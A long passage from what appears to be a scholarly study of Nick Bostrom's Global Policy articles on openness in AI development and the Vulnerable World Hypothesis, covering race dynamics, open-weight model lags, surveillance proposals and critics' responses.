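On 2 January 2016, a correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay, and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". The exchange first became public when OpenAI (2024) quoted it in response to a lawsuit by Musk, and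 it appears in full in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The public promise that Bostrom analysed was therefore stronger than OpenAI's private plan.

### Ten months from report to publication

Bostrom finished *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) in April 2016, and FHI issued it as Technical Report 2016-1. By 4 May, O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) was recommending it to programmers. *Global Policy* accepted the paper on 25 November 2016, put it online on 9 February 2017 and printed it that May. Oxford's repository lists the journal version (Bostrom, 2017) as peer reviewed. The paper reached the journal's readers about ten months after Bostrom finished it, compared with 22 months for the race model.

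The abstract is identical in both versions, and the opening sections differ only in spelling, citation style and other small details. The journal version adds the "Policy Implications" box that *Global Policy* requires. There is no record of what the referees asked for, but any large changes they may have wanted to the opening argument were not made.

Much of the scrutiny may have come earlier. In the report, Bostrom thanks 20 people for comments or help, including the three founders of the AI company DeepMind and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale. The published article adds one name, Miles Brundage, whom FHI had hired that year to work on AI policy.

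### Near-term effects

Bostrom usually uses "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code into the public domain as soon as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. He treats it as a matter of degree along several dimensions, since a laboratory might share its code but not its data, or its goals but not its code. In 2016 Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest research at conferences and sometimes released the code as well. Bostrom suggests that a completely open laboratory might go further and keep webcams and microphones running so that outsiders could follow its meetings.

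Publishing existing work lets more people use it at little cost, although the gain is small because much is already public. The effect on new research is harder to predict. A tradition in economics going back to Joseph Schumpeter holds that firms invest in new ideas partly because they hope for a temporary monopoly on them, so a rule against secrecy could reduce investment. Bostrom lists several reasons why firms would still do research. It keeps their staff up to date and gives them a head start in using what they find. A firm may also own something that the new idea makes more valuable, as a mining company does when it invents a way to reach its own deposits. Firms that let researchers publish also find it easier to hire good ones, because researchers want to build a reputation.

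Bostrom concludes that a single laboratory choosing to be more open would probably speed up progress, while requiring everyone to be open could speed it up or slow it down. Economists still haven't settled the question. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* describes a 2025 analysis by Xu and colleagues in which rivals may learn so much from an open model that investment and welfare both fall.

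He also thinks faster progress would be good in the near term. Self-driving vehicles, for example, might prevent many of the 1.2 million road deaths a year. He expects economic growth to outweigh the harm to displaced workers, though he acknowledges that he is extrapolating from earlier technologies.

### Six months of safety work

Bostrom judges the long-term effects of openness in terms of two problems. The control problem is how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get those empowered by advanced AI to use it for the common good. Openness could affect both by speeding up development, making the race closer and allowing more people to take part.

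The speed of AI development matters most to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Almost 1 per cent of the population dies each year, so if superintelligence could greatly extend life, many people would die before they could benefit if it were delayed even briefly. For someone who gives future people equal weight, the effect of speed is uncertain. Faster development leaves less time for safety research, but a superintelligence that arrived sooner might prevent other disasters, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Bostrom gives these considerations little weight because he expects a modest increase in openness to have only a modest effect on when superintelligence arrives.

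The closeness of the race matters much more to Bostrom's argument. If every developer has the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front. Bostrom imagines a team that has a fully working AI but needs another six months to design, build and test a way of controlling it.

Whether the team can finish those six months of safety work before a rival catches up depends on its lead. In *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, a set of slides from that January, Bostrom (2017) guessed that the lead might be a couple of years if developers shared little, a few months if they shared a lot, and zero if they shared everything. A team with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after the safety work, but a rival would catch up with a team that had a three-month lead when the work was only half done.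 That team would then have to either launch a system it can't control or let someone else go first.

Falling behind is a disaster only if the team that takes over is less careful, and this becomes more likely as the number of close rivals grows. If each rival independently has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to skip the safety work, the chance that at least one is willing is 10 per cent with one rival, 41 per cent with five and 88 per cent with twenty. Bostrom gives no such figures, but he expects a large enough pool to contain at least one team prepared to go ahead. The teams in a large pool would also find it harder to agree to wait.

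Safety measures may reduce an AI's performance rather than delay its development. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a team with a substantial lead could use the safe version without falling behind. Bostrom thinks the team might need to accept this slowdown only until researchers found a control method that reduced performance less, or until the team secured a worldwide agreement against the unsafe kind.

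The race model Bostrom cites supports this part of the argument. Shared code reduces μ, the spread in capability between teams, and in the model a smaller μ never makes the race safer.

Alexander's objection relied on a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human ability in about a month. Bostrom's objection requires only that the safety work take longer than the lead lasts. The speed of takeoff still affects the stakes, because in a slow takeoff a careful team that fell three months behind would keep some influence and might catch up.

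### Many AIs or one

Altman's argument that many AIs would keep each other in check was probably the strongest case for openness at the time. It addresses the real danger that one developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage and not have to answer to anyone. Bostrom agrees that openness makes this less likely and counts that in its favour.

Bostrom doubts that a large number of AIs would protect people. He points out that competition among modern humans did little to protect other hominid species. Openness makes laboratories more likely to use the same public code, so their AIs could all have the same flaw. The AIs might also interact in unintended ways, as simple trading programs did in the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in American share prices.

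Bostrom describes a version of Altman's world that might work. AIs with different goals would compete for human customers, as companies do, and none would be strong enough to seize control. But this arrangement might not last without a state powerful enough to make the AIs obey the law. Without such a state, he suggests, the world could be more like seventeenth-century Europe, with the AIs as the strong states and human populations as small principalities hoping to join the winning alliance.

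Openness also makes a singleton less likely, which Bostrom counts as a disadvantage. A world of many independent powers might be unable to stop someone from releasing a cheap and deadly organism, or to stop the owners of digital minds from copying them until each earned only enough to pay for its own electricity and hardware.

Openness could help or hurt existing governments and companies. If computing power is the bottleneck, sharing algorithms favours whoever can buy the most computers. If the bottleneck is a final idea, sharing the rest gives small groups a better chance. An endnote illustrates the second case with the paper's only equations. Suppose that building an AI takes several key ideas and that every researcher discovers each one at the same constant rate. If a lone researcher has a 1 per cent chance of finding a given idea in the time available, a group of 100 has a 63 per cent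 chance. The group is therefore about 63 times as likely to succeed when only one idea is missing, and 63³, or about 250,000, times as likely when each side has to find three ideas by itself. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows why secrecy favours large organisations.

His answer to Altman is less convincing when he weighs one danger against the other. He concludes that, for someone trying to minimise existential risk, the political effects of a closer race seem negative on balance. Yet permanent rule by a small group with terrible aims could itself count as an existential catastrophe under his 2013 definition, and he does not estimate how likely that is. In another endnote, he concedes that people concerned mainly with those now alive have more reason to want a close race. A future civilisation could be so wealthy that getting some share of its wealth would matter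 far more than getting a large one.

### What to share

Bostrom does not recommend openness or secrecy in all cases. He considers openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may be better at finding dangers than at improving performance. Developers get plenty of feedback on what their system can do but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety. Outsiders may also care more about the public benefit. An unusually conscientious laboratory might do better without outsiders, but Bostrom warns that most groups will believe they are unusually conscientious, whether or not they are.

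Bostrom also favors openness about goals and governance. It helps projects whose aims appeal to many people. A developer that expects to gain from a rival's success also has less incentive to neglect safety. Shared stock ownership, joint research ventures and pledges of collaboration would reduce that incentive further.

Bostrom sees both benefits and risks in openness about capabilities. If a laboratory reveals how far it has progressed, society can prepare, and a government can see when it would need to take over. But he cites the race model as evidence that such disclosure could also make the race more dangerous. He does not mention the model's exception for races in which enmity and differences in capability are both small. Sharing code reduces those differences, so laboratories on friendly terms that publish their code may have less to fear from also disclosing their capabilities.

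Bostrom thinks timing matters most for source code and science. If dangerous AI was still far off in 2016, anything laboratories published then would have spread widely before the final stage of AI development. A laboratory could therefore start open, enjoy the benefits and close later. He treats data much the same way, though users' privacy adds a complication.

The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna replied to the technical report that August in *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016). She agreed that strategic information, such as goals and timelines, differs from technical information, and divided the technical part further. Papers and data seemed safer to publish than code, because it is hard to rebuild a system from a description. A laboratory might also release the code that states an AI's objective but not the code that pursues it, so that the public could check what the AI was for. That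 would work only if the objective were a separate, readable part of the system. In today's language models it mostly isn't, because their behaviour comes largely from training.

Lawyers have since taken this approach further. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide AI into components, from computing power to labour, and argue that openness in each serves some goals and undermines others. An earlier version of their article, *Unbundling AI Openness*, cites Bostrom's paper in one of its first footnotes.

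### A promise that can be withdrawn

Bostrom recognises a serious drawback in the plan to start open and close later. Openness is appealing partly because it works as a promise: developers who expect to share in the benefits of AI, whoever builds it first, have less reason to rush. A laboratory that can stop publishing whenever it likes has made no such promise. As Bostrom writes, "If a policy of openness is reversible, it cannot serve as a credible commitment". He doesn't resolve this problem, but an endnote adds that starting closed might keep more options available if opening up later is easier than closing down.

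In his slides of January 2017, Bostrom suggests a way to avoid the contradiction. He recommends "openness for now", along with the ability to withhold science and algorithms until it is safe to share them and a credible commitment to share AI's benefits and influence. Sutskever's email had drawn almost the same distinction between sharing science and sharing benefits a year earlier. The promise to share benefits is harder to believe than a promise of openness, because anyone can check whether a laboratory has published its code, but no one can test a promise to share future wealth until the wealth exists.

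OpenAI's later history shows how easily people can confuse the two promises. Musk's lawsuit accused the company of abandoning its commitment to open source. In reply, OpenAI quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's "Yup" as evidence that Musk had understood the mission differently at the time.

### What the journal accepted

*Global Policy* published Bostrom's analysis as a research article, although it contains no case study, no data and no formal model apart from the one in the endnote. Bostrom calls it a "preliminary analysis". He says he knows of no academic work that addresses the question directly, and that he aims to introduce some relevant considerations and develop some thoughts on their weight. He takes the possible effects of openness one at a time, asks whether each is good or bad, and says roughly how much it matters. He ranks some effects above others but doesn't assign them probabilities.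 The article hardly explains its methods, although the journal's editors asked authors to explain theirs properly.

At the same time, the Future of Humanity Institute was working on a more formal treatment, which Bostrom's article did not include. In its review of 2016, the institute reported that Brundage had developed a game-theoretic model of openness in AI and was turning it into a computer simulation.

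The reference list has 56 entries, none of them from an international relations journal. About two dozen are works of economics or management, mostly on innovation, patents and open-source software. Bostrom wrote, co-wrote or edited another nine. Seven are about how scientists share their findings, and the rest include law reviews, reports by Goldman Sachs and McKinsey, and several blog posts. Bostrom uses most of the economics to support his discussion of near-term effects, and he relies heavily on his own earlier work when he discusses superintelligence.

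He also doesn't cite IR scholars on subjects they have studied for decades. He considers a balance of power among AIs but cites no work on balances of power. When he mentions that submarine-tracking robots might weaken nuclear deterrence, he cites a blog post. The withdrawn promise is also a familiar problem in IR. In "Rationalist Explanations for War", published in *International Organization* in 1995, James Fearon argued that states sometimes fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Bostrom could have used that literature to ask how a leading developer might make its promise believable.

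Dafoe had commented on the paper, so the omission doesn't show that Bostrom was unaware of the field. The economics of innovation is more relevant to what happens when companies publish their research. FHI did want more expertise in IR, and reported in its review of 2016 that it was recruiting "a leading international relations specialist" from a top American university.

### How far open models trail

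Bostrom's main argument depends on the premise that openness shortens the leader's lead. Some readers adopted this premise immediately. The forum post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* cites the paper to support its claim that OpenAI was helping to create additional close competitors to DeepMind, some of which might care less about safety.

The premise can now be partly tested. According to Chatham House, open-source approaches still seemed to be on the rise in 2017. The most capable models are now closed, meaning that companies let people use them but don't release their trained parameters. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The gap between closed and open-weight models gives some idea of how long a leading closed developer can stay ahead.

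In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months. When it next measured the lag, in May 2026, it found an average of four months since January. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and finds that the lag peaked at almost ten months in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months.

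The gap looks wider on harder or less familiar tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public and by eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen, so the private results are probably the better guide. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting its research on the subject, listed a lag of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber capabilities. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, reports that open models are less robust in use than one would expect from their benchmark scores, for instance with long documents.

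Most of these figures are close to Bostrom's guess of a few months for a world with a lot of openness. A company four months ahead on Epoch's index could not pause for six months to do safety work without open-weight developers catching up. If its real lead is the eight to ten months seen on private benchmarks, it would still be two to four months ahead after the pause. Its lead over its nearest rival may be shorter, because that rival could be another closed company. The figures also start from the date of release, and companies often have stronger models in development.

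It is less clear that openness is the reason the lead is short. Bostrom guessed that the leader would be a couple of years ahead if developers shared little. The leading companies now share much less than they did in 2016, and no such lead has appeared. This may be because other developers still publish and can build on each other's findings, which would support his premise. Or secrecy may not protect ideas very well. Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers, as Bostrom noted, and competitors can learn a good deal from using a rival's product. In that case, a leader that stopped publishing would lose the benefits of openness and gain little time to work on safety. Nobody can observe the same industry without its open releases, so the short lead alone can't show which explanation is right.

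Bostrom's scheme also has no separate category for open weights. He expected that if developers shared their algorithms, computing power would become the main source of advantage. Someone who downloads a trained model gets the result of another company's computing for free. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. But the weights don't provide the computing power needed to train a better model. Open weights therefore spread the ability to misuse AI more quickly than the ability to overtake the leader, and Bostrom's six-month example concerns only overtaking the leader.

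## The vulnerable world hypothesis in Global Policy, 2018 to 2019

In the openness paper, Bostrom worried that a world of many independent powers might be unable to stop someone from releasing a cheap and deadly organism. His fourth article in *Global Policy*, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in print in November 2019, is about dangers of this kind. He asks whether some future invention could wreck civilisation by default, and how much policing and government it would take to prevent that. Most of his examples come from nuclear history, and he discusses the race to superintelligence only in an endnote. But he draws much more on the study of war between states than he did in the openness paper.

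### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

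Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual history. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough to make a bomb. Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the American government closes the physics departments, some of the people shut out will work out the reason. Scientists abroad will discover the method for themselves. After a few cities are destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and enforce the ban with informers, police raids and executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until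 nobody is left who can build a bomb.

The hypothesis generalises from this story. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities with which devastation becomes extremely likely, unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is Bostrom's name for a world order like the present one, and it has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States can't monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
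- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts for over a decade. In 2019, 15 per cent of the population was more than a billion people, and that share is over twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. World GDP fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below the existential catastrophes of his 2013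 article because he wanted to know what would justify drastic measures. Someone who values national sovereignty might still accept a world government if the alternative were a nuclear holocaust.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. It would be very hard to refute because, however long civilisation survives, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it might still be undiscovered.

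### Mass destruction by a few people

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types. Type-1, which he illustrates with "easy nukes", covers technologies so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual" (actors who would destroy civilization if they could) makes devastation extremely likely.

A technology that does more damage per use can be harder to use and still count as a vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, the technology might not qualify, because most cities would probably escape destruction. It would qualify if the same team could instead make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, because one success anywhere would be enough.

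When each attack destroys only one city, the danger comes from the number of attackers. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. In a world of 7.7 billion people, that is over 7,700 potential attackers, who don't need to cooperate or even know about each other.

### A safe first strike

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, already have the means to devastate civilisation, and a new technology gives them a reason to use them. Bostrom's example is the safe first strike.

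By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Nuclear strategists widely believe that this made the Cold War more stable. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards hitting the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis. Submarines did the most to secure the ability to retaliate, because an attacker could not expect to sink them all at once. Keeping nuclear bombers continuously in the air, as the United States did for a time, was very costly and made accidents more likely. Missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack, but a force large enough to guarantee retaliation might also be large enough to disarm the other side.

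Bostrom then imagines different technology, with submarines that are easy to track, warheads fragile enough for one explosion to destroy others over a much wider area, and launches so hard to detect that neither side can fire on warning. Whichever side struck first would survive relatively unscathed, or at least believe it would. Citing Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he writes that mutual fear could easily set off a dash to all-out war.

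Bostrom leaves the reasoning in words, but a few symbols show how the fear builds. Suppose a state values continued peace at 1, being attacked first at 0 and attacking first at v. It thinks its rival will attack with probability p if it waits. Waiting is then worth 1 − p, and the state does better to attack when

p > 1 − v

If the rival can retaliate, attacking first is nearly as bad as being attacked. With v at 0.05, the state would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking. If a first strike is safe and v is 0.8, a suspicion of just over 20 per cent is enough. The rival is making the same calculation, and because each side knows this, each has another reason to raise p, its estimate of the chance that the other will attack.

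The scenario is plausible. In one endnote, Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period when the Americans could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. In another, he cites Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argued in *International Security* in 2017 that better sensors, data processing and drones were making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. He also reports disagreement over how dangerous the Cold War was. By one estimate, the chance of avoiding nuclear war was below 50 per cent, while the international relations scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk was consistently very low.

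Bostrom then adds profit to fear as a motive for attack, drawing on international relations research on the gains from conquest. Some scholars hold that conquest is much less profitable in post-industrial economies and that this has helped to keep the peace. Bostrom cites Stephen Brooks's 1999 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, among others, and notes Peter Liberman's dissent in *International Security*. A new technology might reverse the trend, for instance if automated manufacturing made raw materials more valuable or population growth made farmland vital again. In the inequality above, v could then exceed 1, and a state would gain by attacking even a rival it didn't fear.

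### Small harms and bad luck

In Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability, no single actor can devastate civilisation, but a great many have reason to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up. He illustrates this with a worse version of global warming. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the world might have faced warming of 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C. He also imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their yearly income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt that many people.

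Type-0 is an accident. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. During the Manhattan Project, other scientists had calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. If the atmosphere had been flammable and the mistake had been in that calculation instead, life on Earth would have ended in 1945.

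Even this disaster might not have been purely bad luck. If the calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and settling the matter would have taken another ten years, the project's leaders might still have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb. Bostrom treats that case as a Type-2a vulnerability, because rivalry would have led them to take the risk. He reserves Type-0 for cases in which well-coordinated actors would have made the same mistake. His clearer example of Type-0 is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter called strange matter.

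In an endnote on superintelligence, Bostrom cites the race model and returns to the developer who must either launch an unsafe AI or let a more reckless rival go first. This too would be a Type-2a vulnerability, although the developer would be risking devastation rather than attacking deliberately. Elsewhere Bostrom lists AI among possible black balls, along with biological weapons and drone swarms, and mentions AI software for surveillance.

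### Four ways to stabilise the world

Civilisation could survive even if the hypothesis is true. Bostrom considers protecting it by restricting technology, changing people's motives, or strengthening preventive policing and global governance, but he expects little from the first two.

Stopping all invention worldwide would cause permanent stagnation, which Bostrom considers an existential catastrophe in its own right. Governments and funders could more sensibly slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy isn't worth making bombs easier to build. But this approach only delays the danger if no adequate defence ever arrives.

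Changing motives does little to reduce Type-1 risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a new technology would require one attacker or thousands. If the number could lie anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely, halving the residual is a shift of about 0.3 orders, or 5 to 10 per cent of that range. Changing motives helps more with a safe first strike, where a handful of states make the decisions. Bostrom remarks that this scenario would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

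The remaining options, policing and governance, address different problems. Only extremely effective policing could stop a lone attacker whom punishment doesn't deter. Policing would do little about a safe first strike, where the state itself is the danger, and could make matters worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. For threats from states, he wants a global institution that could, for example, order all nuclear weapons dismantled and send in inspectors. Some biological threats would require both policing and global governance, since a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would leave everyone exposed.

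Bostrom describes the extreme form of policing in a vignette with a deliberately Orwellian name, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to human officers. He estimates the cost at $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 7.7 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion, which in 2019 was under 1 per cent of world GDP at purchasing power parity but slightly over at market exchange rates.

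Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build such a system after a specific danger appeared. If a scientific paper was published and a blog post explained how to misuse its findings, they might have only days or hours. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, though he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would itself be a risk. Requiring several independent parties to approve any use might reduce that risk.

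Bostrom's requirements for global governance are just as narrow. It must reliably prevent the worst disasters, but the hypothesis does not require it to be democratic or fully legitimate. One dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough. This is close to the singleton of his earlier work, which he now presents as protection against many technologies as well as a possible result of one.

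### Anarchy above and below the state

International relations (IR) scholars use "anarchy" to mean that no government stands above states, which doesn't imply chaos. In an endnote, Bostrom explains that his semi-anarchic condition differs in that it comes in degrees, is meant to be neutral between the schools of IR, and includes what he calls anarchy "at the bottom". Even well-run states, for example, can't prevent every murder. IR theorists can usually ignore this because a murderer doesn't threaten the international system, but one who could easily make a nuclear bomb would.

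The safe first strike is closer to standard IR. It is an extreme case of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Robert Jervis argued in *World Politics* in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Bostrom uses the term "security dilemma" once and doesn't cite Jervis, though his scenario fits the argument well. Jervis thought technology could make the dilemma milder as well as worse. Bostrom draws the more drastic conclusion that, with enough inventions, one may eventually make it unmanageable.

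Many IR scholars would resist the step from there to global governance. Waltz thought nuclear weapons had made anarchy safer, and Robert Keohane argued that states can cooperate through institutions without a world government. Bostrom cites the Cold War as evidence against relying on such cooperation. Both superpowers accepted that they might be annihilated, they and their allies spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, and after decades of effort the two agreed only to limited disarmament. He concedes in an endnote that the Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with ozone depletion.

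Bostrom says much less about how a world government could come about. A reader commenting on the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* objected that the semi-anarchic condition is probably a stable equilibrium, because any power that began to dominate would frighten everyone outside it into attacking. An attempt to leave anarchy could therefore cause the great-power war it was meant to prevent. This objection is essentially the balance-of-power theory that international relations scholars have debated for generations, and Bostrom doesn't discuss it.

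Bostrom's argument also has precedents within IR. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, point to the "nuclear realists" of the early atomic age, who wrote about geopolitics and the survival of civilisation, including John Herz, the political scientist who coined the term "security dilemma". Bostrom cites none of their work.

### From working paper to journal

Bostrom put the paper on his own website in 2018. Someone had posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum by 9 November, according to the forum's entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, and the economist Robin Hanson published a reply, also titled *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), on 16 November. A Chinese translation, Bostrom's *弱势世界假设* (2018), gives the version number as 3.15. Bostrom presented the idea at the TED2019 conference, in what the University of Oxford called a "lively session". Wiley put the article online on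 6 September 2019, ten months after the forum post, and it appeared in the November issue.

The central argument was settled before publication. The forum post that drew the comment about equilibrium quotes the working paper's definitions and conclusion. The definitions are identical to those in the journal version, and the conclusion differs by a couple of words. Bostrom may have softened at least one passage. An early reader quoted the draft as considering "preemptive assassination" of likely attackers, while the published article refers to preemptive incarceration.

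Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees and 32 people who commented, including the political scientists Allan Dafoe and Thomas Homer-Dixon. The referees' reports are not public, so it is unclear what changes they requested. The journal accepted a 22-page conceptual article with 55 endnotes, far longer than its stated limit for research articles. The article has no dataset or formal model. Bostrom uses historical episodes mostly as starting points for counterfactual scenarios. He claims only that the concepts help bring important considerations to light, and says that proving the hypothesis is not a primary purpose.

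Unlike the openness paper, the article cites work from core IR journals, with two articles from *International Security* and one from the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. All three support the section on the safe first strike, so Bostrom evidently used IR where he thought it helped. He uses them as premises for his scenarios but doesn't try to add to the debates they come from, which a referee for either journal would probably have expected him to do.

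Bostrom is blunter in the "Policy Implications" box than in the article itself. He tells officials that a general defence against easy mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" and doesn't mention the dangers of such surveillance. He also suggests milder measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines.

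### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

Hanson admired the paper but doubted the assumption that made it seem urgent, which was that ever smaller groups could do ever more damage. Many people in technology were saying this in 2018 about guns, germs, planes and computer hacking, but Hanson had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also cited Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at FHI, who had found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. An index of weapon lethality that Sandberg had looked at rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

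Bostrom can accept all of this, because the hypothesis doesn't predict a trend. In the Szilard story, a graph of small-group destructiveness would have looked flat until someone wired up the glass and metal. Measures based on cost can also mislead, as a reader of Hanson's post pointed out, since a thief doesn't pay what it cost to build a weapon. And a trend among small actors has no bearing on a safe first strike. Hanson's objection still weakens the practical case, because a rising trend would have been the most natural evidence that a black ball was near. Without it, Bostrom has mainly thought experiments to show that one exists.

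Hanson also complained that Bostrom looked for new benefits of strong government but not for new dangers. Bostrom had left the dangers aside partly because they were already well known. Hanson answered that the benefits are well known too, and that anyone extending the subject into the distant future should look for unfamiliar examples of both. He thought extreme scenarios made a poor basis for policy, since equally extreme ones could support less government. His criticism of the article's balance seems right, though Bostrom would reply that he had offered one consideration and not a verdict, as the article says repeatedly.

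### Surveillance and totalitarianism

Bostrom told his TED audience that mass surveillance and global governance carried "huge downsides and indeed massive risks", as Futurism reported. He claims that the hypothesis provides a *pro tanto* reason for them, one that counts in their favour but that other reasons may outweigh. Critics have often missed this qualification. When a reader raised it against the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, its author admitted to some loose wording but maintained that the narrower claim was also wrong.

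Milan M. Ćirković of the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade makes a different argument about totalitarianism in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a preprint on the PhilSci Archive, a repository for the philosophy of science. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. Surveillance could then create more of the would-be destroyers it is supposed to control, who would seem to justify more surveillance. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a young astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death in the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

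*Global Policy* published Ćirković's article under "Policy Insights", not as a research article. The journal's website lists it among the articles released online ahead of an issue. The manuscript is labelled "in press", and the archive's record dates the preprint to 2024.

Repression could plausibly enlarge the apocalyptic residual, but a novel can't show how often this happens, and real cases are mixed. Of the two groups Bostrom uses as examples, Aum Shinrikyo formed in democratic Japan, while Al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri had spent years in Egyptian prisons. If, as in Bostrom's arithmetic, halving the residual removes only 5 or 10 per cent of the Type-1 risk, then doubling it through repression adds a similarly small amount. An effective surveillance system might prevent more attacks than it provoked, but an ineffective one could easily provoke more than it prevented.

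Ćirković describes his proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework, not criticisms of it. He proposes resisting totalitarianism and mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that researchers can find the black balls before anyone draws them. He overlooks the first line of the "Policy Implications" box when he says that Bostrom mentions technology policy only once, but he is right that Bostrom mostly treats discovery as random. A good map would make selective restriction far more practical, but it would also show would-be attackers where to look, a problem Ćirković doesn't address.

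The sharpest criticism came from security scholars, also in *Global Policy*. Sears had argued there, in *Existential security* (2020), that threats to humanity should be treated as security matters, with humankind rather than the nation as the thing to protect. Responding to Sears three years later, Hobson and Corry call Bostrom's article the most dramatic sign of where an "uncritical embrace of security logics" may lead. They distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which only makes future harm possible. Governments have long used threats to justify emergency powers, and if risks can justify them too, the emergency never has to end. Hobson and Corry also fear that a powerful few would define humanity's interests and enforce them through the existing international hierarchy.

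Ćirković defends Bostrom against them in an endnote, saying that the measures Bostrom proposes grow only in proportion to the danger. This describes the article's reasoning fairly, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Bostrom wants the surveillance system in place before anyone can see the danger clearly, when nobody could say what response would be proportionate.

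## Which papers reached security studies journals, 2018 to 2022

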